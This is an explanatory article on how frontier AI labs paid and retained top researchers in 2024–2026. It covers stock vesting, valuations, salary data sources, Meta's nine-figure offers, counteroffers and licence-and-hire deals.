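# Pay for top AI researchers at the leading labs, 2024–2025

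## How a researcher's pay is made up, and what salary data show

Pay for top artificial intelligence (AI) researchers rose steeply in 2024 and 2025, as the few companies building the most capable AI models, known in the industry as frontier labs, competed to hire the same people. The main competitors were OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The competition became general news in mid-2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A figure like that can refer to cash or stock, and to one year's pay or several years', so it is hard to interpret without knowing how a pay package works.

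In May 2025, eight sources gave Reuters estimates of the number of elite AI researchers that ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand. Most are "individual contributors", whom employers value for their own technical work rather than for managing others. Recruiters believe that a very small number of them made outsized contributions to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Altman wrote in late 2023 of "10,000x" researchers, ten thousand times as effective as the average. That figure is not based on any measurement, but it suggests how highly employers valued such researchers. Pay did not always decide where researchers went. Noam Brown, a researcher whom several companies courted in 2023, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer was not the best financially. Brown accepted it because OpenAI would commit people and computing power to the work.

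### The parts of a package

Base salary is the steadiest part of a senior researcher's pay, but often a small part. Some recruits also get a signing bonus, a payment for joining that is separate from salary and stock. People who leave another employer usually give up stock there, and the new employer may compensate them for it. Meta's 2025 offers combined large cash bonuses with compensation for forfeited stock, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

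Most of a researcher's pay usually comes as stock. Publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta grant restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares later. Until it restructured in 2025, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), a claim on future profits rather than ordinary ownership. Many OpenAI employees got more from PPUs than from salary.

An award of either kind vests, meaning that it becomes the employee's property gradually, usually over four years. The schedule often starts with a cliff, typically a year long, during which nothing vests, so someone who resigns in the eleventh month leaves with no stock. A shorter schedule raises annual pay even when the award stays the same size. Reuters reported that Google DeepMind shortened vesting on some packages from four years to three, which increases the stock vesting each year by a third.

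Vested stock in a private company is hard to turn into cash. OpenAI's staff could sell their PPUs only in a tender offer, a sale the company arranges in which investors buy from employees. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes one that took months to negotiate and let some of the staff cash out. OpenAI's paperwork also used to let the company cancel a departing employee's vested units if the employee did not sign a waiver of legal claims within 60 days. The company dropped that rule in May 2024, after the rule became publicly known.

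Reports of pay commonly use two totals. Total compensation is salary, bonuses and the value of stock for one year. Headline value is the full reported worth of a package over all its years, before accounting for conditions, vesting or changes in the share price. Comparing one person's headline value with another's total compensation can therefore mean comparing four years of pay with one.

### One grant, several salaries

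OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not publicly traded in 2024 and 2025, so their shares had no daily market price. Staff had to rely on the valuation from the latest funding round, which is the price new investors paid per share multiplied by the number of shares. That price can be months old. The valuation may also overstate the value of employees' holdings, because investors' shares often carry protections that staff shares lack, and each new issue of shares reduces existing holders' percentage of the company.

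An invented example shows how much a researcher's pay can depend on the lab's valuation. A researcher joins a private lab that investors value at $100 billion. The offer is a salary of $400,000, a signing bonus of $400,000 and stock worth $8 million, vesting in equal parts over four years with a one-year cliff. Just before the researcher's first anniversary, the lab raises money at a new valuation. The table leaves out tax and the issue of new shares, and is based on the new valuation holding for the rest of the four years.

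| | Valuation stays at $100 billion | Rises to $300 billion | Falls to $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock vesting each year | $2.0 million | $6.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Salary plus that stock | $2.4 million | $6.4 million | $1.4 million |
| First year, with signing bonus | $2.8 million | $6.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Whole package over four years | $10.0 million | $26.0 million | $6.0 million |
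| Cash in a later year with no tender offer | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |

The same contract can therefore be described as paying $400,000, $1.4 million, $2.4 million or $6.4 million a year, and "a $26 million package" would also be accurate. In its accounts, the company generally records the expense of stock given to staff, called stock-based compensation, at the stock's value on the day of the grant, so that expense would stay at $2 million a year in all three columns.

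The date of joining matters for the same reason. A second researcher who gets the same $8 million grant after the rise to $300 billion receives a third as many shares. OpenAI's recruiters once promised researchers between $5 million and $10 million a year, mostly in stock, if they started before a share sale closed, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. Stock granted after the sale would carry a higher valuation and have less room to rise.

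Employees do not always sell their shares when they can. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan for Anthropic staff to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. When the sale closed in April, investors wanted more shares than employees were willing to sell, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). Most likely, many employees thought the price was too low, though taxes or not needing the cash could also explain their decision.

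Some of this uncertainty has since gone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, confirms that its stock had no public market before then. According to Negi's *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (2026), the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, listed in June, and Parekh, in *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), expected OpenAI to list in 2027. The pay figures that circulated in 2024 and 2025 still rest on private valuations.

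### Pay as employees report it

The most quoted source on pay at technology companies is Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their employer, level, salary, stock and bonus. A level is a rung on the employer's career ladder, and the site publishes average pay and pay ranges for each one. It is useful because it counts stock, which most other sources leave out.

GOBankingRates' *OpenAI Engineers Earn $900K Per Year* quotes the site's averages for a level 5 software engineer at OpenAI: $301,583 in salary and $604,167 a year in stock, for a total of $905,750. The stock, two-thirds of that total, depends on what a unit of OpenAI was worth when each person made an entry. Someone who copied the numbers from an old offer letter would have entered a very different amount for the same grant than someone who looked up the current value.

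The Financial Times took pay ranges from the same site around the start of July 2025, at the height of Meta's recruiting. AI engineers at Meta reported earning between $186,000 and $3.2 million, and those at OpenAI between about $212,000 and $2.5 million. OpenAI had the higher median, though, so its typical engineer probably earned more. The newspaper did not report how many entries each range was based on, and if there were few, a single one could set the maximum.

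Those maxima look low compared with what recruiters and insiders told reporters. The Financial Times reported in the same article that some top AI engineers made more than $10 million a year, and that typical packages for people of that standing were between $3 million and $7 million. Reuters' sources said that top OpenAI researchers regularly received over $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. If they were right, the highest pay listed for OpenAI on Levels.fyi was about a quarter of what the company's top researchers earned. This gap is unsurprising, because a person with a unique contract has little to learn from a salary website and could be easy to identify on it. Self-reported data therefore describe the pay of the labs' ordinary engineers fairly well, but are almost no use for understanding the pay of the people who made the news.

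### Visa filings and job adverts

American companies that sponsor foreign staff under the H-1B visa programme for specialised workers must tell the Department of Labor what salary they will pay. These filings are public, and because the law requires them, they are more reliable than salaries that employees post anonymously online. Nguyen (2025), in *What top US tech firms pay their employees*, points out that the filings cover only base salary, not bonuses or stock.

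Business Insider reviewed the filings in mid-2025, and its findings were widely reported. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* shows that they cover few people. OpenAI paid 29 technical staff between $200,000 and $530,000. Anthropic paid 14 people between $300,000 and $690,000, and the highest-paid was a research engineer. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, paid four people between $450,000 and $500,000. All of these filings predate Meta's hiring drive.

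A fuller table of 2025 filings is available for OpenAI under its legal name, *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It lists 155 records, with a median salary of $310,000 and a range from $150,000 to $685,000. The maximum is well above the $530,000 in the earlier reports because more filings had come in. Shibu (2026), in *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*, places the $685,000 salary among the research scientists, whose salaries started at $245,000. Research engineers averaged $324,000, less than the $378,333 for hardware engineers, even though rivals were competing for the research engineers. Salaries in the filings were 3.3% lower than the year before, which the mix of jobs may explain. Still, base salaries did not reflect the bidding for OpenAI's staff, which was fiercest that year. This fits the view that the labs competed with stock and bonuses.

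The filings also miss most of the workforce, because they leave out citizens, permanent residents and people who came on other visas. Until recently, the number of filings was very small. Fortune (2026) counted roughly 10 certified applications from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 60 in the same quarter of 2026.

Job adverts are the other public record, since California and some other states require employers to print a pay range. The ranges are close to the visa figures, as one would expect from two measures of base salary:

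- OpenAI advertised $266,000 to $445,000 for a software engineer working on tools that monitor its systems, with stock and a possible bonus on top.
- Anthropic's adverts for software engineers, which Zero G Talent's *Software Engineer at Anthropic* tabulates, had a median range of $320,000 to $405,000 for 38 mid-level posts, and $323,000 to $485,000 for 28 at the senior rank of "staff" engineer.
- The SpaceX unit that succeeded xAI offered $180,000 to $440,000 plus stock in SpaceXSI's *Exceptional Software Engineer*.
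- Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Verified Code Generation, DeepMind* (2026) offered $207,000 to $301,000 plus stock, and asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience.

The top of that last range is about 1.5% of the $20 million a year that, according to Reuters, the same lab had offered the researchers it most wanted. Companies fill those jobs by calling candidates directly instead of advertising.

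### A check from company accounts

OpenAI's British subsidiary has to publish accounts, which cover everyone on its payroll, not only those who choose to report their pay. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, says that 110 employees received £87 million in pay and £168 million in stock in 2025. That is an average of £2.3 million, or roughly $3 million at the October 2026 exchange rate.

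Stock made up 66% of the total, almost the same share as in the Levels.fyi average for a level 5 engineer. Pay without stock averaged about £790,000, or just over $1 million, which is more than the highest base salary in any of OpenAI's 2025 visa filings. Bonuses probably account for much of the difference. If so, the filings and adverts understate even the cash that OpenAI's staff receive. The average covers 110 people, but the office employs sales, marketing and government-affairs staff as well as researchers, who receive the largest packages. A few very large awards could pull the average far above what most of the office earns.

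### From postdoc to top researcher

*The economics of superstar AI researchers*, published by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, combines these kinds of evidence. Its estimates of annual pay, which it describes as ballpark, start at around $50,000 for a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary university contract after the doctorate. Tenure-track professors earn more, researchers at frontier labs earn about a million dollars, and a few "superstars" earn more than $30 million, some 600 times a postdoc's pay.

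Epoch AI based the lower half of its pay scale on surveys, taking postdoc pay from National Science Foundation data and professors' pay from the 2024 Taulbee survey of computer scientists. For the ordinary lab researcher, it used Levels.fyi entries for levels 4 and 5 at OpenAI. That figure is therefore subject to the site's problems with small samples and outdated stock prices, and it uses one company to represent all the labs. The $30 million figure comes from news reports. Between $1 million and $30 million, there is no systematic data, only the pay ranges that recruiters and unnamed insiders have given to reporters.

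Whether the premium for AI work is still growing depends on where a researcher falls in the pay range. Recruiters at the firm Harrison Clarke told the Financial Times that mid-level to senior research scientists at big technology companies could expect $500,000 to $2 million in 2025, up from $400,000 to $900,000 in 2022. The bottom of the range rose by a quarter, while the top more than doubled. The newspaper compared this with $180,000 to $220,000 for senior software engineers outside AI, but those figures are base salary, while the researchers' figures are total pay. A fairer comparison is the average for top engineers at big technology companies, which Reuters, citing the pay tracker Comprehensive.io, put at $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in stock. Compared with that average, a research scientist at the bottom of the 2025 range earned no premium, and one at the top earned nearly four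 times as much.

Average pay at OpenAI's London office doubled in a year, from £1.1 million in 2024, although a rising valuation could explain part of the increase without any larger stock grants. High offers continued into 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that the labs were still hiring from one small pool that August, and that some researchers were eager to get stock in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing. Some of them also thought the high pay would not last, because AI systems might soon do more of the work of building new models.

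## Meta's 2025 offers and how rivals kept their staff

Meta was in a weak position when it began bidding for researchers in 2025. Developers had given its newest model, Llama 4, a lukewarm reception, and several of its top AI researchers had left in recent years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started recruiting in person for a team of about 50 people to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons better than humans. The team became the core of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta formed in June under Alexandr Wang, who arrived as part of Meta's investment in the data company Scale AI.

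Before Altman described Meta's offers as enormous, Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* had given a range of seven to nine figures, which could mean anything from $1 million to nearly $1 billion. It also cited Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, who said that Meta was offering more than $2 million a year and still losing researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

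### The $100 million claim

In mid-June 2025 Altman said on the podcast *Uncapped* that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman described signing bonuses of $100 million and even higher yearly compensation. Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

Altman probably had good information, because employees who want a counteroffer tell their employer what a rival has promised. But they also have a reason to quote the highest number they can, and Altman may never have seen a contract. The claim also helped OpenAI, because it made the people who stayed look loyal and could make a recruit whom Meta offered $10 million feel undervalued. The Decoder (2025) wondered whether Altman had heard the figure from staff or was trying to disrupt Zuckerberg's recruiting.

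Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied on 26 June at a company meeting leaked to The Verge. *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) quotes him complaining that Altman was suggesting "we're doing this for every single person". Altman had said "a lot of people", so Bosworth was rejecting a broader claim than the one Altman made. According to *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025), Bosworth implied that a few candidates for very senior leadership roles might have received offers of that size. He said these were packages with several components rather than signing bonuses.

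Bosworth was better placed than Altman to know the terms. But he was addressing Meta's existing staff, most of whom had no prospect of such pay, so he had good reason to make the offers sound rare. Even so, he did not deny that some reached nine figures, which suggests that some did.

Lucas Beyer had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. The same day, he posted on X that the three had not received $100 million signing bonuses and called the rumour "fake news". This is the only first-hand testimony from a recruit. It is convincing, but it covers only three people and one component of their pay, and Beyer did not say what their whole packages were worth. Altman had never linked the $100 million figure to these three.

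At the start of July, Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. According to The Decoder, Wired's unnamed sources had direct knowledge of the offers and said that at least ten had gone to OpenAI staff. Other outlets disagreed about these ten offers. heise online's *Meta courts OpenAI employees* treated all ten as being this large, whereas Information Age wrote that supposedly none of the people on $300 million packages were from OpenAI. Both could be right if OpenAI's staff received such offers and turned them down. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the claims false and said that others had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages.

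Wired's report that some of the stock vested immediately helps to reconcile these accounts. Because Meta is publicly traded, a recruit can sell vested shares, so stock that vests on arrival is close to a cash signing bonus. Altman could have heard such a grant described as a bonus, while Bosworth could truthfully say that it was something else. Meta probably made a small number of offers worth $100 million or more in the first year, mostly in stock, but there is no good evidence that it paid anyone $100 million in cash just for signing.

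Even on that narrower reading, the sums were very large. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025) compares them with the median pay of chief executives at large listed American companies, which was $17.1 million. Lutz (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* that Meta's research engineers had base salaries of up to $440,000.

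### Three named packages

Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected the pay figures that major news organisations had reported for three researchers. Bloomberg reported on Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's AI models. The New York Times reported on Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme and worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The Wall Street Journal reported on Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier spent 11 years at Meta.

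| | Ruoming Pang | Matt Deitke | Andrew Tulloch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported headline value | More than $200 million | $250 million | Up to $1.5 billion |
| Period | "Several years" | Four years | At least six years |
| Average per year | Tens of millions of dollars | $62.5 million | Up to $250 million |
| Reported conditions | Specific milestones | Up to $100 million possible in the first year | Top bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price |
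| Response to the offer | Accepted | Accepted | Refused; joined months later on undisclosed pay |
| Meta's response | No comment on recruits' pay | No comment on recruits' pay | "Inaccurate and ridiculous" |

None of these figures shows how much money anyone received. Pang's award depended on milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*, and Pang left after about seven months. If the award had been worth $200 million and had vested evenly over four years with no cliff or milestones, Pang would have earned about $29 million in that time. The actual amount could be much lower, or higher if Meta paid a large part at the start.

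The $1.5 billion Tulloch figure is the least reliable guide to actual pay. It assumed the highest possible bonuses and what PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise* describes as "extraordinary stock performance". Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October 2025 on different, undisclosed terms. Some later coverage confuses the two deals. CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*, for instance, reports the refusal but also says Meta hired him with the $1.5 billion package.

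### OpenAI's counteroffers and bonuses

OpenAI was paying to keep researchers before Meta approached them. Nolan cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and stock worth over $20 million, to deter people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI negotiated with individual researchers again in June 2025. Bosworth told Meta's staff that OpenAI employees were not joining because Altman was countering Meta's offers.

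Counteroffers reward employees for getting outside offers, and they did not prevent a run of departures. By 28 June, less than two weeks after Altman said that none of the best people had accepted, at least eight OpenAI researchers had agreed to join Meta. One was Trapit Bansal, who had helped create o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Fortune named four others that day: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the loss of those four "huge" in a post and later deleted it. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote an angry internal memo, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI's leaders began to rethink pay across the company.

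The result was a much broader "special one-time award", which Altman announced to OpenAI staff on Slack in August 2025, the day before the planned launch of GPT-5. About 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the workforce, according to NDTV. They were researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. The top researchers were to get mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers an average of hundreds of thousands. According to TechBriefly (2025), OpenAI would pay in quarterly instalments over two years, and each person could choose cash, stock or a mixture.

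A researcher awarded $5 million would receive $625,000 a quarter, or $2.5 million a year. That is a fortieth of the $100 million that Wired's sources described as first-year pay at Meta, so the award could not have kept anyone with an offer of that kind. It was better suited to keeping the much larger group whom a rival might tempt with an extra million or two. Because the money was paid in instalments, a researcher who left after six months would presumably give up most of it.

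Social media posts soon falsely described the award as a $1.5 million bonus for every OpenAI employee. Two-thirds of the staff were not eligible, and the typical eligible engineer would get well under $1.5 million. The number may have lasted because it resembles one the Wall Street Journal later reported, that OpenAI's stock-based compensation for 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That figure is an average of ordinary stock awards across the company, including very large ones, and is unrelated to the August payment.

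OpenAI also cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish the cliff (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). This ended only the initial wait and did not give new staff all their stock at once, though the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) could suggest otherwise. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the change would let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first stock arrived.

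Removing the vesting cliff makes a job offer more attractive but does little to retain anyone who accepts it, because someone who resigns in the fifth month can now leave with some stock. OpenAI evidently thought the gain in recruiting was worth the greater risk of losing new staff.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind used both stock and contracts to keep researchers. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it had shortened some vesting schedules and given AI researchers stock outside the normal annual cycle. A company can make such a grant as soon as it thinks someone may leave.

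Google DeepMind also used non-compete clauses in Britain, where it has its headquarters. These stop a departing employee from working for a competitor for a fixed time. Nolan reports that they lasted six to twelve months for some researchers, who stayed on full salary. The cost to Google is small compared with an offer from Meta, and a year is long enough for much of what a researcher knows about unreleased models to go out of date. A rival also has to be willing to wait for the person. But the clauses only delay a move, and they are generally void in California, where most of the competing labs have their main offices.

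Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's most senior technical leaders, stayed when Meta tried to recruit him in 2025. Jack Rae, a principal researcher, left for Meta, and so did three people who had worked on Google's Gemini models. Departures continued in 2026. Fortune reported on defections from the lab in June, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with three senior researchers to found a start-up.

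xAI shortened its own wait for stock in the summer of 2025, a change that Nusca likens to OpenAI's. It was recruiting from Meta at the same time. Musk said that August that many strong Meta engineers were joining xAI without "insane" starting pay, a remark that served as an advertisement for xAI and a criticism of Zuckerberg. The movement later went the other way. After SpaceX took over xAI, The Information counted more than 50 recent departures from the combined AI unit, with Meta and Thinking Machines Lab among the companies hiring its staff.

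### Anthropic's refusal to match

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in July 2025 that he had told the whole company it would not adjust anyone's pay in response to an offer from Meta. Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and gives everyone at that level the same terms, without negotiation. Amodei's main reason was that it would be unfair for someone to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had chosen to pursue them. He also thought that special deals would damage the company's culture, and that Meta was trying to buy commitment to the mission, which he believed could not be bought.

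The retention figures fit this account. Nolan cites a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of Anthropic employees hired at least two years earlier were still there, against 64% at Meta. But SignalFire published its report before Meta's summer recruiting, so the figures don't measure how well the policy worked against nine-figure offers. Two Anthropic researchers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, went to Meta in 2025.

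Anthropic's employees also had a financial reason to stay. The company's valuation was rising quickly, and those who left would give up their unvested stock. A company whose shares are multiplying in value can refuse to match offers with much less risk of losing staff than one whose shares are flat. This explanation is hard to separate from Amodei's, because the people who believed most in the company's mission probably also expected its stock to rise.

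### Who declined, who joined and who left

In 2025 Meta failed to recruit Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who had turned down better-paid offers in 2023. It also failed to recruit other OpenAI staff whom Wired interviewed. At least one of them thought a move would take about the sums reported, while others doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta. A person quoted by Goldman (2025) had predicted that huge pay "will not stick if the company feels unstable", because the best researchers choose labs that their peers respect.

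Meta's money still brought in a strong team. Besides the eight from OpenAI, Meta recruited Pang and three other AI specialists from Apple, and hired the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross to help lead the work. Meta found it harder to keep everyone. Within weeks Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Four people told the newspaper that Meta responded by giving Zhao the title of chief AI scientist. Stone replied that Zhao had been a co-founder and leader of the lab from the start, which does not contradict the report. If the report is right, a large pay package was not enough to keep one of Meta's most important recruits, who stayed after Meta added a title and authority.

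However, early accounts of an exodus were exaggerated. The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* distinguishes the division, which had thousands of employees, from TBD Lab, the small team of star researchers inside it. Meta said in August 2025 that one active member of TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left, less than a month after joining. The press had also counted Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal as departures, but they had never started work in the team. Several people had left other parts of the division.

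The more significant departures came in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* reports that Pang moved to OpenAI in February, after OpenAI had spent several months recruiting him. Outlook Business says Pang had told colleagues he was happy at Meta. Tulloch resigned in September, less than a year after joining. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says Tulloch did not tell colleagues where he was going next.

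Two of the three researchers with the best-known packages left Meta within a year of joining. If Meta was paying for long service, that is a poor return, although Tulloch's case suggests that it may have got the particular project it wanted. But the sample is tiny, and the press is far more likely to report a famous researcher's resignation than another year in the same job. Without knowing how many of the 2025 recruits are still at Meta, we cannot say whether they leave faster than researchers elsewhere.

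High turnover was not confined to Meta. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had joined Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Barret Zoph, a third co-founder, left OpenAI for Google that month. Unvested pay does little to keep researchers in such a market, because the next employer can replace whatever they give up. Some people also leave for reasons that higher pay would not resolve. Jacob Cookson resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

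By 2026 Meta was making counteroffers of its own. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave* reports that Meta offered some engineers who resigned extra stock if they stayed, worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million and vesting over three years. The grants above $1 million all went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. They only had to say they were resigning, not show an offer letter.

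## Paying for whole teams through licensing deals and acquisitions

Meta recruited most of its 2025 star hires one at a time. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already hired groups of founders and researchers from start-ups through licence-and-hire deals, in which a large company pays to license a start-up's technology and employs its key people without buying it. The press often calls this a "reverse acqui-hire". In an ordinary acqui-hire, a company buys a start-up mainly to get its staff, sometimes only a few engineers.

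### How a licence-and-hire deal works

An early example was Microsoft's deal in March 2024 to hire employees of Inflection AI, a two-year-old start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, described the terms in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, and its job offers depended on that waiver. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which Inflection could still use and license to others. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It also increased Inflection's credit line and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for a transition period.

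The CMA kept the prices confidential, but Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* gives reported figures of $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. According to Hu and Varghese's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, Inflection used the licence fee to pay its investors, some of whom got 1.5 times what they had put in. The investors therefore profited much as they would have in a sale, although Microsoft had not bought the company.

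Returns varied for investors in other start-ups. *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that those who had put $414 million into Adept, which was developing AI agents, roughly got their money back. Adept's founders arranged the repayment with money from Amazon, which did not pay the investors directly. Investors in the chatbot company Character.AI received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in its last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

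The people who move get a job and a pay package at the larger company, and founders may also receive money for their shares. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He made hundreds of millions of dollars from Google's deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Much of that probably paid for his stake in the company rather than for future work. Less is known about the other researchers, and the CMA withheld even the combined value of Microsoft's job offers.

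The start-up keeps its name, its technology and some cash, but usually has to lower its ambitions. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses and, five months after the deal, announced limits on free use of Pi. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and built its chatbots on open ones such as Meta's Llama. Adept kept about $25 million and a third of its staff.

| | Date | Reported price | People hired | The start-up afterwards |
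|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Most of about 70 staff, including two co-founders | New managers; sells to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed; roughly $440 million went to investors and the company | Two-thirds of staff, including five co-founders | Makes AI agents for businesses |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two co-founders and 30 of about 130 staff | Runs chatbots on other developers' models |
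| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and roughly 40 staff | Sold to Cognition within days |

*Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*, by Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes, gives the Inflection headcount, *Amazon Onboards Adept* gives Adept's, and Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* gives Windsurf's. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced a larger licensing deal, worth $20 billion, with the chip start-up Groq and hired Groq's founder.

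### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta bought shares instead of a licence when it recruited Alexandr Wang. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. That price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Because Meta also got nearly half of a working business, the $14.3 billion should not be counted as the cost of hiring Wang.

But within weeks Scale cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors, according to a letter from US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) to the competition authorities. Google, its largest customer, and many others left because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor. If Meta expected Scale to lose those customers, it was paying more for Wang and the other recruits than the price of the shares alone would suggest.

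When Meta hired Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, it also reportedly took a stake in NFDG, the venture fund the two ran together. Such a stake would give Meta a share in the start-ups the fund has backed, which it would keep even if Friedman and Gross left.

### The price per person

Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI comes to about $84 million for each of the 32 people it hired. The $2.4 billion deal for Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, comes to about $57 million for each of the 42 people hired. Both averages are close to the yearly value of the largest packages that Meta reportedly offered to individuals. The headcounts are approximate. Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Google hired 20% of the staff, which would be about 26 people at $104 million each.

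The same calculation for Inflection gives only about $9 million per person if Microsoft hired all 70 staff, and somewhat more if it hired fewer. Google's figure for Character.AI was about nine times as high, probably because the startup's owners held out for a higher price rather than because the recruits were that much more valuable. At $88 a share, Character.AI was worth about $2.5 billion, so if all the shareholders sold at that price, almost all of the $2.7 billion went to buying them out. Those shareholders included the founders Google was hiring.

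A rough correction is possible for Windsurf. According to EMARKETER's *Google and Cognition divvy up Windsurf to boost AI coding*, the $2.4 billion covered both the licence and "multiple years" of pay for the people Google hired. *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid* cites one source who put the investors' payout at about $1.1 billion, after they left more than $100 million in the company. Subtracting both amounts leaves about $1.2 billion, or $29 million for each person hired. Over four years, a period chosen only for illustration, that is about $7 million a year, compared with the $3 million to $7 million that the Financial Times gave as typical for top AI engineers. Even the $7 million figure probably overstates what most of the group earned, because the founders likely received far more than the rest.

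The technology may account for little of the price. Albergotti notes that AI models become obsolete quickly, and Amazon said it did not want to own Adept's business or technology. The CMA thought a start-up's existing technology was unlikely to stay competitive without a team to develop it. If so, the buyers were mainly paying to get people, even though much of the money went to investors. Founders who may want to raise money again have a strong reason not to leave their backers with a loss, so repaying the backers can be part of the cost of hiring the founders. The $84 million is therefore a fair estimate of Google's cost per hire from Character.AI, but a very poor estimate of what those people were paid.

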